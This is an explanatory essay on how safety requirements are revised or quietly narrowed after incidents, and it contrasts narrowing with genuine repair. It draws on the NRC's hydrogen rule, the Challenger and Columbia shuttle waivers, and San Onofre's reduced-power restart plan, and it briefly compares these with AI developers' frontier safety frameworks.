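# How safety requirements are revised after incidents, and how to detect revisions that promise less

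## What a documented safety claim is, and what a review can do to it

A documented safety claim is a written statement that a system has a safety property, or that its operator will do something to keep it safe, under stated conditions. Engineers have long written such claims for reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and since 2023 AI developers have done so for their most capable models. After an incident, the people in charge can change the system, the document, or both. A review can therefore end with every action closed and a new document approved while the defect that caused the incident is still in the system.

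### The documents and who approves them

The smallest unit is the safety requirement, a written rule about what a system or its operator must or must never do for safety. An invented example is "If pressure exceeds 150 bar in any operating mode, the system trips the pump within 2 seconds," where tripping the pump means shutting it down automatically. Engineers usually derive such a rule from an analysis of what could go wrong, and whoever is responsible for the plant's safety approves it. In regulated industries, the regulator writes some of the rules. The safety function is the action that prevents the harm, which in this example is stopping the pump before a pipe bursts.

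A design basis gathers the functions, conditions and limits for a whole plant or machine. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, reproduces the US nuclear definition, which covers the specific functions of each component and the values that designers chose as "reference bounds for design". The 150 bar limit would be one of those values. The company that runs the plant maintains the design basis, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plant against it. If the old limit is missing, nobody can tell whether a new one is looser. In the mid-1980s, NRC inspectors found that some of these companies had inadequate design-basis information, according to a draft NRC guide also titled *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases*.

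A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the pump, it would include test records of the trip and a calculation that the pipework survives two seconds above 150 bar. The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its procedure in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). A contractor often writes the case, and a safety committee and any independent auditor review the report that summarises it. An official with delegated responsibility for safety authorises the report and thereby accepts the risk. Incidents are among the listed reasons to revise the case. Under the ASEMS procedure, reviewers should question the whole case if new evidence undermines an argument they had accepted, and the remedy may be to take the system out of service.

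A waiver is formal permission to operate a system that does not meet a requirement. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) requires the applicant to explain why compliance is impossible or undesirable, how the risk changes, what other measures will manage it, and when, if ever, the system will comply. If human safety is at stake, the people taking the risk or their representatives must formally agree to it. The agency's chief of safety and mission assurance makes the decision, but can delegate it to a programme's own safety authority except in areas such as nuclear flight safety and the certification of spacecraft for crews. An older set of slides, NASA's *Waiver Process*, allows permanent relief only from requirements that do not apply at all, and rules out expense and difficulty as grounds.

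Change control is the procedure for deciding who must review and approve a change to a system or its safety documents. It varies considerably between industries. For US nuclear operators, for example, a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines which changes they may make without the regulator's prior approval.

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to these documents is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer states which model capabilities are dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. The nonprofit evaluator METR compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The December 2025 edition lists twelve companies with a published framework, and all twelve frameworks provide for their own revision. The developer both writes and approves its framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework,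 comply with it and review it every year. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that they must also publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days, but no regulator has to agree to the change beforehand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

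### Six responses to a slow sensor

Suppose the pressure passes 150 bar while the pump is starting. The sensor lags, so its reading reaches 150 three and a half seconds later, and the pump stops half a second after that. The pressure peaks at 156 bar. Nothing bursts, but the trip took four seconds and the rule allows two. Whatever raised the pressure set off the incident. The sensor's lag is the underlying fault, the defect that made a late trip possible.

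The plant can replace the sensor with a faster one and leave the promise as written. To confirm that this fixes the fault, someone has to test the trip on the installed pump rather than rely on the supplier's data sheet. A clogged line between the pipe and the sensor could cause the same lag, and a new sensor would not fix that.

Raising the limit to 160 bar does not shorten the lag. If the same event happened again, peaking at 156 bar, it would not trip the pump or count as a breach. In a worse event, the pump would still trip two seconds late, and the delay would start at a higher pressure.

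If the rule applied only at full power, this incident would also no longer count as a violation, since it happened during start-up. But the pump relies on the same sensor at full power, so the plant still cannot meet the narrower requirement.

Another option is to make an operator responsible for the trip. The operator relies on the same slow sensor and also needs time to notice the reading and act on it. If the revised requirement keeps the two-second limit, no operator could meet it, and if it drops the limit, it openly promises less.

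Relocation means moving a commitment out of the governing document and into a companion document or a recommendation. Moving the rule to a guidance note may change only one word, from "shall" to "should". In NASA's directives, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a good practice that NASA recommends but nobody has to follow. The pump behaves as before, but a few years later an engineer who wants to remove the trip doesn't need anyone's permission.

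Finally, the plant can delete the rule. The trip may keep working, four seconds late, for as long as the pump lasts, but without the rule, a ten-second lag would not be a breach either.

### Narrowing and repair

Five of those six responses are narrowings, revisions that make the document promise less by covering fewer conditions, setting a looser limit, imposing a weaker duty or omitting a function. Only the new sensor is a repair, a change that removes the underlying fault or reliably stops it from causing harm. Any revision after an incident therefore raises two separate questions, whether it narrowed the requirement and whether anyone repaired the fault. The answers combine in four ways.

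| | Someone repaired the fault | Nobody repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement kept or strengthened** | A faster sensor; the 150 bar rule stands | The old sensor; the 150 bar rule stands and the next late trip breaches it |
| **Requirement narrowed** | A faster sensor, and a limit of 160 bar | The old sensor, and a limit of 160 bar |

In the top right cell, the plant's operators are in the uncomfortable position of knowing they cannot meet their own rule, but the gap stays on the record and an inspector can act on it. A temporary waiver belongs there too, because the requirement remains with a dated exception and the plant must still make the repair.

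In the bottom right cell, the incident can happen again without breaching anything. Unless the old rule was mistaken, this is the worst of the four outcomes. It also leaves the fewest traces, because later auditors will compare the pump with the new rule.

The bottom left cell is the hardest to judge. A plant that fits a better sensor may have learned from the same tests that 160 bar is harmless. It may equally have used a real repair to disguise a looser limit that it had wanted for years. The repair isn't evidence for the looser limit, which needs its own justification.

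The two questions also require different evidence. Anyone with both versions of the text can check for narrowing by asking whether the new wording permits some behaviour that the old wording forbade, and formal methods exist for doing this rigorously. Repair concerns the machine or the organisation, so establishing it takes test results, drawings or an operating record. Outsiders often have only the texts, in which case the answer to the second question is "unknown". A single revision may also tighten one commitment and loosen another. It is better to judge each commitment separately, since an overall verdict can hide the loss of a whole safety function.

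### When a weaker rule is justified

Some requirements should be removed. The 150 bar figure might be a copying error in a system whose pipes can withstand 250 bar. A relief valve installed later might already keep the pressure below 140 bar, which would make the trip unnecessary. Or stopping the pump during start-up might cut off coolant to other equipment, in which case the requirement is itself a hazard.

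The evidence for any such change should address the reason for the old rule, not just the cost of meeting it. It should cover every operating mode that the old text covered and identify what will protect the pipe from now on, and someone with no stake in the outcome should check it. An argument for 160 bar deserves more suspicion if it first appears the week after a late trip than if it rests on years of testing.

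In 2003 the NRC removed a requirement for hydrogen recombiners from its reactor rules and documented its reasons in unusual detail. Reactor fuel sits in metal tubes called cladding. When the cladding overheats, it reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen, which can burn or explode inside the containment, the strong building around the reactor. A recombiner combines hydrogen with oxygen to form water.

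The requirement was only partly a product of Three Mile Island, the 1979 partial meltdown in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003) recounts that the agency adopted its rule on combustible gas in October 1978, months before the accident. The rule required plants to plan for a loss-of-coolant accident in which up to 5 percent of the cladding oxidised, but about 45 percent oxidised at Three Mile Island. The NRC responded in December 1981 with an amendment that required recombiners at plants that had relied mainly on purging the gas or repressurising the containment. It also required the smaller containments of two boiling-water designs, Mark I and Mark II, to hold an inert atmosphere in which hydrogen cannot burn. A 1985 amendment required operators of two other vulnerable designs, the Mark III and the ice condenser, to control the hydrogen produced if 75 percent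 of the cladding oxidised. They installed igniters that burn the gas off before it accumulates.

The 2003 rule deleted the requirements for recombiners and backup purge systems, together with the 5 percent release that had justified them. Two decades of research had shown that this release was too small to cause early failure of any type of containment. The danger came from severe accidents that produced far more gas, against which this equipment was ineffective. Inerting and igniters could handle those larger releases, and the NRC kept the requirements for both. In the table's terms, this is a narrowing with the fault repaired, and the repair came about twenty years before the narrowing.

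The NRC also declined three requests from the industry side. Bob Christie of the firm Performance Technology, who had petitioned for the change in 1999, had also asked the agency to stop requiring hydrogen and oxygen monitors, to stop requiring a well-mixed atmosphere in the containment, and to let designers of future reactors assume that 75 percent of the cladding reacts instead of 100 percent. The NRC did lower the quality grade of the monitors. When a vendor warned that commercial instruments might fail under radiation and airborne particles, the NRC answered that the monitors still had to work in accident conditions and that inspectors could cite a licensee who neglected this.

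Two smaller deletions removed safety requirements that could themselves be dangerous. The 1981 amendment had forbidden operators to vent gas from the reactor's high points if doing so would "aggravate" the challenge to the containment. But venting can let cooling water reach a damaged core, so obeying the ban could have made an accident worse. The rest of the vent requirement moved to another section of the regulations and remained binding, so moving a requirement between documents need not weaken it. The other deleted requirement, from the same period, gave operators 30 minutes to get the hydrogen monitors running. Utilities found in simulator training that meeting this deadline pulled people away from more urgent tasks.

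Outsiders had several chances to object. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Hydrogen Control Measures and Effects of Hydrogen Burns on Safety Equipment* says that the National Research Council reviewed the hydrogen research in 1987 and judged inerting adequate and igniters reasonable for the designs that used them. The NRC put draft wording online in 2001 and later published responses to 14 comment letters. Its independent reviewers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, recommended approval in *Draft Final Risk-Informed Revision to 10 CFR 50.44* (2003). All three commissioners then voted in favour. One of them, Edward McGaffigan, remarked in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2003) that this was supposed to be the easiest rule change of its kind, with the "soundest technical basis", but had still taken far longer than planned.

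Some parts of the justification were weaker than others. For gas that builds up after the first day, the NRC relied on severe accident guidelines that the industry had adopted voluntarily, so a voluntary commitment replaced part of a binding rule. For the inerted plants, the NRC argued that recombiners cost more to maintain than preventing a very late containment failure was worth. A citizens' group, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, complained that the change served the licensees' finances and rested on limited data from Three Mile Island. The research programme was a good answer to the second complaint. The group also pointed out that igniters need electricity and asked the NRC to require that they work during a total loss of power. The NRC's response to this request was weaker, because it referred the matter to a separate inquiry that was still open. McGaffigan voted for the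 rule but hoped that the inquiry would lead to additional measures.

The NRC looked at hydrogen again after the Fukushima accident of 2011, in which Japanese reactors lost all power. In *Measurement and Control of Combustible Gas Generation and Dispersal* (2020), it rejected a petition for stricter controls. It was reviewing its own earlier decision, but it had new simulations. In simulations of the Surry plant in Virginia, which has a large containment without igniters, the oxidised share of the cladding was mostly between 35 and 83 percent, and hydrogen combustion never caused early containment failure. For ice condenser plants, early failure occurred only in runs that assumed the igniters did not work. By then the NRC had arranged backup power for the igniters under an order it issued after Fukushima.

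## The space shuttle: how damage the design forbade became an accepted risk

The NRC rewrote its hydrogen rule openly after two decades of research, but NASA, the US space agency, left two of its design requirements for the space shuttle in place while repeated flights breached them. Managers justified the launches in other documents, including waivers, problem reports and slides for pre-launch reviews. One requirement concerned the booster rockets, and a leak in a booster joint destroyed the shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The other concerned debris from the fuel tank, and in 2003 a piece of the tank's foam insulation fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. All seven crew members died in each accident.

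### A joint that lost its backup

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters attached to an external tank. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. At the "field joints", which workers assembled at the launch site, the rim of one segment slotted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings sealed the gap, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. According to the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither organisation expected any hot gas to touch the O-rings.

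NASA's programme requirements of June 1977 stated that the redundancy of almost every flight system "shall not be less than fail-safe", meaning that the system could suffer a failure and still end the mission successfully. For the joint, this meant that the secondary O-ring had to hold if the primary failed.

That same year Thiokol filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches when it should have closed. The movement took pressure off the O-rings and could leave the secondary one with nothing to seal against. Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable" and recommended reshaping the joint. He drafted two more memos, in 1978 and 1979, which the branch chief signed. The Commission found no reply to either.

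NASA also ranked components by the consequences of their failure. According to the Rogers Commission, the failure of a Criticality 1 component meant the loss of the crew or vehicle. A Criticality 1R component had a backup, so both would have to fail to cause such a loss. In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as 1R, although, according to the entry, nobody could verify the backup once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Further tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that Ray was right. On 17 December 1982 they changed the joint to Criticality 1 and described a leak past the primary O-ring as a "single-failure point".

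The reclassification did not relax any requirement, and it made the record more accurate. But the record now showed that the joint did not meet the fail-safe requirement, so the joint needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, seven days before the next launch. Two other officials told the Rogers Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied.

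Thiokol's case for flying with one working seal relied partly on the Titan III, a reliable military rocket with a single O-ring in each joint. The comparison was poor because Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to hold back much of the gas, whereas the shuttle's O-rings had to take the full pressure with only putty in front of them. Several managers also continued to believe that the backup would work unless the parts fitted unusually badly, though neither the waiver nor the list of critical items mentioned this belief. In February 1985, a headquarters review still accepted O-ring damage partly because of "redundancy", more than two years after NASA had declared that the joint had none.

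### A safety margin for burned O-rings

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. It burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Marshall did not enter the damage in the problem-tracking system, and nobody raised it at the headquarters review for the next flight.

After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more joints, Thiokol argued that flights could continue. It calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Marshall concluded in its problem report that erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

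The margin between those two figures is about 5 percent. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half, but he was comparing a more favourable test with the worst field-joint damage seen so far. More seriously, the calculation applied only to a ring that had already sealed. Gas still flowing past the ring would remove rubber much faster. The argument also included a figure for how much of the seal could burn, but no explanation of why it was burning when it was never supposed to.

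Part of the explanation was a safety check in which technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to look for leaks. The air blew holes in the putty, and those holes later funnelled hot gas onto the rubber. At the original pressures of 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, one field joint had a problem in the first nine flights. After NASA raised the pressure to 200, more than half of the missions had field joint problems. Both organisations knew about this side effect and had a real reason to accept it, since the putty could hide a faulty ring at low pressure, but they were causing some of the damage themselves.

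Cold was also part of the problem. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature up to then, and soot blew past primary rings in both boosters. Thiokol then measured how well a compressed O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. In a launch, the seal had well under a second to work. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

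### The launch constraint

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary O-ring had apparently never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, when the model's predicted maximum was by then 0.070 inches. The secondary O-ring had eroded by 0.032 inches. Mulloy responded in July by imposing a launch constraint, a formal block on flying. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint stood until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight.

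Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He testified that he had also waived it for Challenger, although the Commission found no record of that waiver. By his account, a constraint required much less than the 1980 definition did. Managers had to present the latest damage at the pre-launch review and check that it lay within their "experience base" and that the earlier analysis still held. The test had narrowed from whether the problem would recur to whether it was getting worse, without any edit to the 1980 letter.

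He did have a technical argument. The nozzle joint had passed its leak check at 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure at which the putty could hide a bad ring. Later checks at 200 would expose one. The higher pressure addressed one cause of the April failure, but not the cold or the opening of the joint. Marshall recorded no constraint for the field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger, even though Thiokol's engineers considered them the greater danger. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report constraints to the next level of management, and it did not.

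The constraint then disappeared from the tracking system. In December 1985 Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems closed, and Thiokol asked to close this one while its engineers were still looking for a solution. When asked why, Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, said, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, somebody at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was a mistake and that he had rejected the request, but reviewers of the Challenger flight saw no open constraint.

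Nobody redesigned the joint in the eight years between Ray's first report and Challenger's last flight, partly because Thiokol disputed his measurements for most of that time. The "referee" test meant to settle the dispute was still unfinished when Challenger flew. NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints in April 1984 and got its final answer in August 1985, which described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol set up a task force that month and listed 43 possible designs for the field joint, but committed only eight to ten engineers to the work. One of its members, Robert Ebeling, began a progress report in October with the word "HELP!" Some of the better designs would have taken years to introduce. The only way to protect crews in the meantime was to stop flying, and the Commission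 found that management had never called for this.

On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, and their managers overruled them. The participants had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged O-rings and had seen no pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed one. Challenger's joints were at 31 degrees, and all four earlier flights at 63 degrees or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66 degrees or above.

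### Foam

Foam on the external tank kept the liquid propellants cold and prevented ice from forming. NASA's specification required designers "to preclude the shedding of ice and/or other debris" that could endanger the crew, the vehicle or the mission, or delay the next flight. It also required that "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank", apart from normal wear of the surface under heating. The safety of the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, depended on these requirements because its heat shield only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, a tiny amount of energy.

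The shuttle failed to meet the requirement on its first flight, in April 1981, after which NASA replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that no mission had met the debris requirements. It also traced what NASA decided about each major loss of foam. The largest pieces often came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-shaped wedge of foam where a strut joined the tank to the orbiter.

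| Flight | What happened | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | The ramp lost a piece 19 by 12 inches | Logged an "in-flight anomaly" and closed it after repairing the orbiter's tiles |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Foam came off the tank and part of the ramp | Made vent holes in nearby foam and closed the anomaly |
| STS-35, December 1990 | Foam came off in about ten places | Closed the anomaly as "not a safety-of-flight concern" |
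| STS-50, June 1992 | The ramp lost a piece 26 by 10 inches, and the orbiter had its largest area of tile damage | One office called it an "accepted flight risk" and another denied that it was a safety issue |
| STS-56 and STS-58, 1993 | Foam came off other parts of the tank | Closed the anomalies as "in-family", meaning within past experience |
| STS-87, November 1997 | The orbiter had 308 marks from debris | Tested changes over nine flights and closed the anomaly when shedding reached an "acceptable level" |
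| STS-112, October 2002 | The ramp lost a piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which gouged a booster's insulation | Assigned an "action" instead of an anomaly |

Engineers tried to fix the foam, but they relied partly on a mistaken theory of why it came off. NASA closed the STS-87 anomaly on the basis of an "acceptable level" of foam loss that was just the usual amount. The labels also did not fit NASA's own definitions. An accepted risk was supposed to be one that NASA understood and considered unlikely to recur, but NASA did not understand why foam came off, and it came off on most flights.

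NASA had also had a much clearer warning in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate. The mission's commander later said that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. NASA removed that source of debris by changing the nose-cap material, but this left the orbiter no better protected against foam.

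The last entry in the table mattered most. NASA had to solve an in-flight anomaly or prove it harmless before the next launch, but did not have to do so for an "action". NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, as with every earlier ramp loss that NASA had noticed. The programme's managers chose an action instead, due on 5 December 2002, and later postponed it until after Columbia's flight. Their choice removed the duty to resolve the problem before the next launch without changing the "no debris" requirement.

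At the review for the next flight, STS-113, on 31 October, the tank project presented slides giving its reasons for flying. It falsely stated that the ramp's design had not changed. It also said that experienced workers had applied the foam and that the chance of a foam loss was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". NASA's safety office put the chance of no foam loss from the area at 99 percent, using a run of 61 flights that left out three known losses. The Board estimated a foam loss on about one flight in ten. NASA's head of safety questioned the reasoning, and the meeting agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". This description was more candid, but the hardware did not change, as had happened with the joint in 1982.

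Managers had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior officials denied that the deadline created undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board found the workforce more convincing.

The review for Columbia's flight did not discuss the October loss. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, foam from the left bipod ramp broke the heat shield on the leading edge of Columbia's left wing. Engineers who saw the strike on film asked for images of the wing in orbit. Managers, who regarded foam as a maintenance matter, refused. The orbiter broke up during re-entry on 1 February.

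### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of this pattern in her 1996 book on Challenger, which popularised the phrase "normalisation of deviance" (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). The phrase describes how people come to treat a departure from the design as normal because each decision to tolerate it becomes a precedent for the next. In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that the warnings at NASA were hard to interpret because bad flights alternated with good ones, the worst damage followed conditions that seemed unlikely to recur, and frequent minor damage began to look like normal operation.

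Her other idea is structural secrecy. A problem's seriousness can stay hidden even if nobody conceals anything, because organisations have layers and overseers rely on the people they oversee for information. The same mechanism could leave gaps in an AI developer's changelog.

Normalisation describes the foam case well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no paper trail of mounting concern about the foam, and the labels became steadily more relaxed. Normalisation describes the O-ring case less well. Marshall's engineers objected from 1977 onwards, and in July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in writing that a field-joint failure could cost lives. Even Mulloy thought the April damage serious enough for a launch constraint. These people did not regard the erosion as normal, although the procedure for flying in spite of it had become routine. The documents in the Rogers report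 show that the joint was changed from Criticality 1R to 1, although some paperwork went on using the old label. The Board wrote that NASA had later demoted it from 1 to 1R, which overstated the parallel between the two cases.

The booster programme offers good evidence of structural secrecy. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that named cold as a concern was reduced to a single chart before it reached headquarters, and the chart did not mention temperature. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known about the seal. Such testimony is hard to reconcile with Vaughan's statement that everyone at the agency knew about both problems. But headquarters was informed at times. It signed the 1983 waiver, and in August 1985 it received a full history of the erosion in a briefing that the Commission judged detailed enough to require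 a fix before the next flight. With foam, senior managers knew that pieces were coming off but lacked an independent analysis of what a piece could do to a wing.

Critics object that Vaughan's account makes the Challenger disaster seem an inevitable result of office routine and lets individuals off too lightly. The Rogers Commission had been harsher. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall, it concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. The failure to report the launch constraint supports the critics, because it broke a rule meant to prevent such silence. Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette, but the Board replied that a player of Russian roulette knows the gun may be loaded. Neither inquiry's account suggests that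 managers expected to lose a crew, and several of them sincerely believed in a backup that had been ruled out in their own paperwork.

However, the Board's support for Vaughan does not independently confirm her theory. She worked on its staff, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. Her theory also does not easily explain the defects that NASA did not normalise. Under the same pressures, NASA stopped flying to repair cracked fuel ducts. Vaughan answers that the cracks were an obvious threat, whereas the foam and O-ring problems were ambiguous. That is plausible, but problems are much easier to sort into those two groups after an accident.

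### What NASA changed

After Challenger, NASA repaired the underlying hardware fault by redesigning the field joint with a metal lip that limited its opening, a third O-ring and heaters. It resumed flights in September 1988. The agency also reviewed every item on its critical list and let engineers attend all levels of the pre-launch reviews. The Commission had asked for rules on launch constraints, for records of the reviews and for an independent safety office with authority over all the others.

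The organisational repairs were less durable. Vaughan recounts that NASA created the new safety office but never gave it direct authority, and that safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. Budget cuts in the 1990s then reduced their numbers and moved more of the work to contractors. The Board therefore asked for a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA hurried to open a safety centre before the Board had published its report, then discovered that the centre was different from what the Board wanted.

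NASA also removed the bipod ramp, fitted heaters in its place and had crews inspect the heat shield in orbit. On the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off a different ramp on the tank and missed the orbiter. NASA grounded the fleet again, removed that ramp and resumed flying a year later. Smaller pieces of foam kept coming off.

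## San Onofre: a plan to restart at 70 percent power

Unlike NASA, which kept its shuttle requirements and flew in breach of them, Southern California Edison proposed to change a requirement before restarting a reactor at San Onofre, the nuclear plant it ran near San Clemente, California. The licence for Unit 2 required the tubes in its steam generators to stay intact over the "full range of normal operating conditions". In January 2012 a tube of the same design leaked in Unit 3. Edison later asked the NRC to add a footnote ending that range at 70 percent power, and it planned to run Unit 2 without first replacing the generators.

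### New generators under the old licence

In a reactor of San Onofre's type, hot water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator. The water around the tubes boils, and the steam drives a turbine. The tube walls hold the pressure of the reactor's cooling water and keep radioactive material out of the steam, so if a tube bursts, the reactor loses coolant and radioactive material can get into the steam.

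Edison replaced Unit 2's original generators in 2009–10 and Unit 3's in 2010–11, after nearly thirty years of service. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the new ones. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), each had 9,727 tubes, 377 more than its predecessor, and a different type of tube support. It also lacked a cylinder that had braced the plate at the base of the tubes. Edison nevertheless treated the change as a like-for-like replacement. It obtained an amendment in 2009 for related changes to its rules on tube integrity, but it did not ask the NRC to approve the new design.

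The rule that allowed this is 10 CFR 50.59. An operator may alter its plant or procedures without prior approval if the change does not affect the technical specifications, which are the operating conditions written into the licence. The change must also pass eight tests against the plant's safety analysis report, the document that describes the design and analyses possible accidents. The operator needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

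1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of safety-related equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. worsen the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally;
4. worsen the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
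7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to establish the design bases or analyse safety.

The operator answers these questions itself and keeps a written record, which NRC inspectors sample every three years. The rule spares the agency many small decisions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014) reports about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year nationwide. Replacing steam generators under the rule was also normal. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them that way since 1989, and six had replaced them after an amendment.

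Most of the eight questions are about what a change would do, and the operator answers them using its own analysis and its supplier's. If those analyses miss a new way for the equipment to fail, the operator can answer "no" to the fifth and sixth questions in good faith.

### The leak

On 31 January 2012, radiation alarms alerted the operators of Unit 3 to a leak in a generator that had run for less than a year. The licensing board put the rate at about 82 gallons a day, and Southern California Edison put it at about 75 and rising. The operators shut the reactor down before the leak reached the legal limit, and little radioactivity escaped.

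Inspections then found that more than 150 tubes in each of Unit 3's two generators had worn against their neighbours. More than 100 of these had lost at least 35 percent of their wall thickness, the point at which Edison had to plug a tube and take it out of service. Eight tubes, all in one generator, failed pressure tests in March. The NRC sent an inspection team that month (NRC 2012), and the team reported that these eight tubes lacked the structural integrity that the technical specifications required. Unit 3 had thus already failed to meet the kind of requirement that Edison would soon ask to change for Unit 2.

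The cause was fluid elastic instability. Above a critical speed, steam flowing past a tube gives it more energy than it can shed, so the tube swings further and further. Steam with little water in it makes this worse, because water damps the motion. Each tube was an upside-down U, with flat bars on either side to stop it from vibrating. In Unit 3 the bars pressed too lightly on the tubes, so the tubes slid along them in the plane of the U and struck the next tubes in the column. One unstable tube could make its neighbours unstable too.

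Edison acknowledged that nobody had seen this in-plane form of vibration in a U-tube steam generator before. Mitsubishi had evaluated only out-of-plane vibration. It had hired consultants with experience of large steam generators, and they raised concerns about its flow model. The NRC (2013) found that Mitsubishi had not rigorously evaluated all of those concerns, and that the result was a "significant design deficiency".

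Unit 2 was shut for refuelling when Unit 3 leaked. Unit 2's generators had the same design, but only one pair of tubes showed this type of wear, and it was less than 15 percent deep. Edison said small manufacturing differences had left Unit 2's tubes in firmer contact with the bars. Mitsubishi had built Unit 3's generators closer to the specification, even though they had more of this wear. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2012) called the explanation poorly documented and "more convenient than factual". Even if it was right, it gave limited reassurance, because wear at the bars would loosen the contact over time.

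### Five months at reduced power

In March 2012, Edison agreed to keep both reactors shut until the NRC had reviewed the company's response, and the NRC recorded Edison's commitments in a confirmatory action letter. On 3 October, Edison's chief nuclear officer, Peter Dietrich, submitted a restart plan for Unit 2 only (Dietrich 2012, *Confirmatory Action Letter*).

Edison had already plugged the two worn tubes and others that resembled the worst ones in Unit 3, about 3 percent of the total. It planned to run the reactor at no more than 70 percent power and shut it down within 150 days of operation to inspect the tubes. It would also install more sensitive radiation detectors on the steam lines, upgrade the vibration monitors and train operators to recognise a leak sooner. Dietrich described the power limit and the early inspection as interim measures. A project team would work on a long-term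 repair.

Edison argued that lower power would make the steam slower and wetter, removing the conditions for the instability. At 70 percent, steam conditions would fall within the range of similar generators that had run without this problem. Edison hired three firms, AREVA, Westinghouse and Intertek APTECH, to assess the tubes by different methods, and each concluded that the tubes would hold for longer than 150 days. If the calculations were wrong, Edison expected the inspection to find the wear before any tube failed.

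NRC staff sent more than 70 questions, including one about how fast the tubes had worn. One of Edison's assessments had calculated the rate by dividing the depth of the damage in Unit 3 by the unit's entire first operating period, about eleven months. In *Request for Additional Information Regarding Response to Confirmatory Action Letter*, the NRC's project manager, Randy Hall (2012), pointed out that the vibration had probably started later, so the tubes would have worn faster. Another Edison assessment estimated that the damage had taken between 2.5 and 11 months to develop. The lower figure is half the proposed interval between inspections, although it came from a reactor running at full power.

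### Where the "full range" ended

The technical specification required the tubes to keep their structural integrity during start-up, power operation, standby and cool-down, and in the accidents the plant was designed to withstand. It also required a threefold margin against bursting at "normal steady state full power operation". The licence defined full power as 3,438 megawatts of reactor heat. The safety case in Edison's restart plan covered operation only up to 70 percent of that power.

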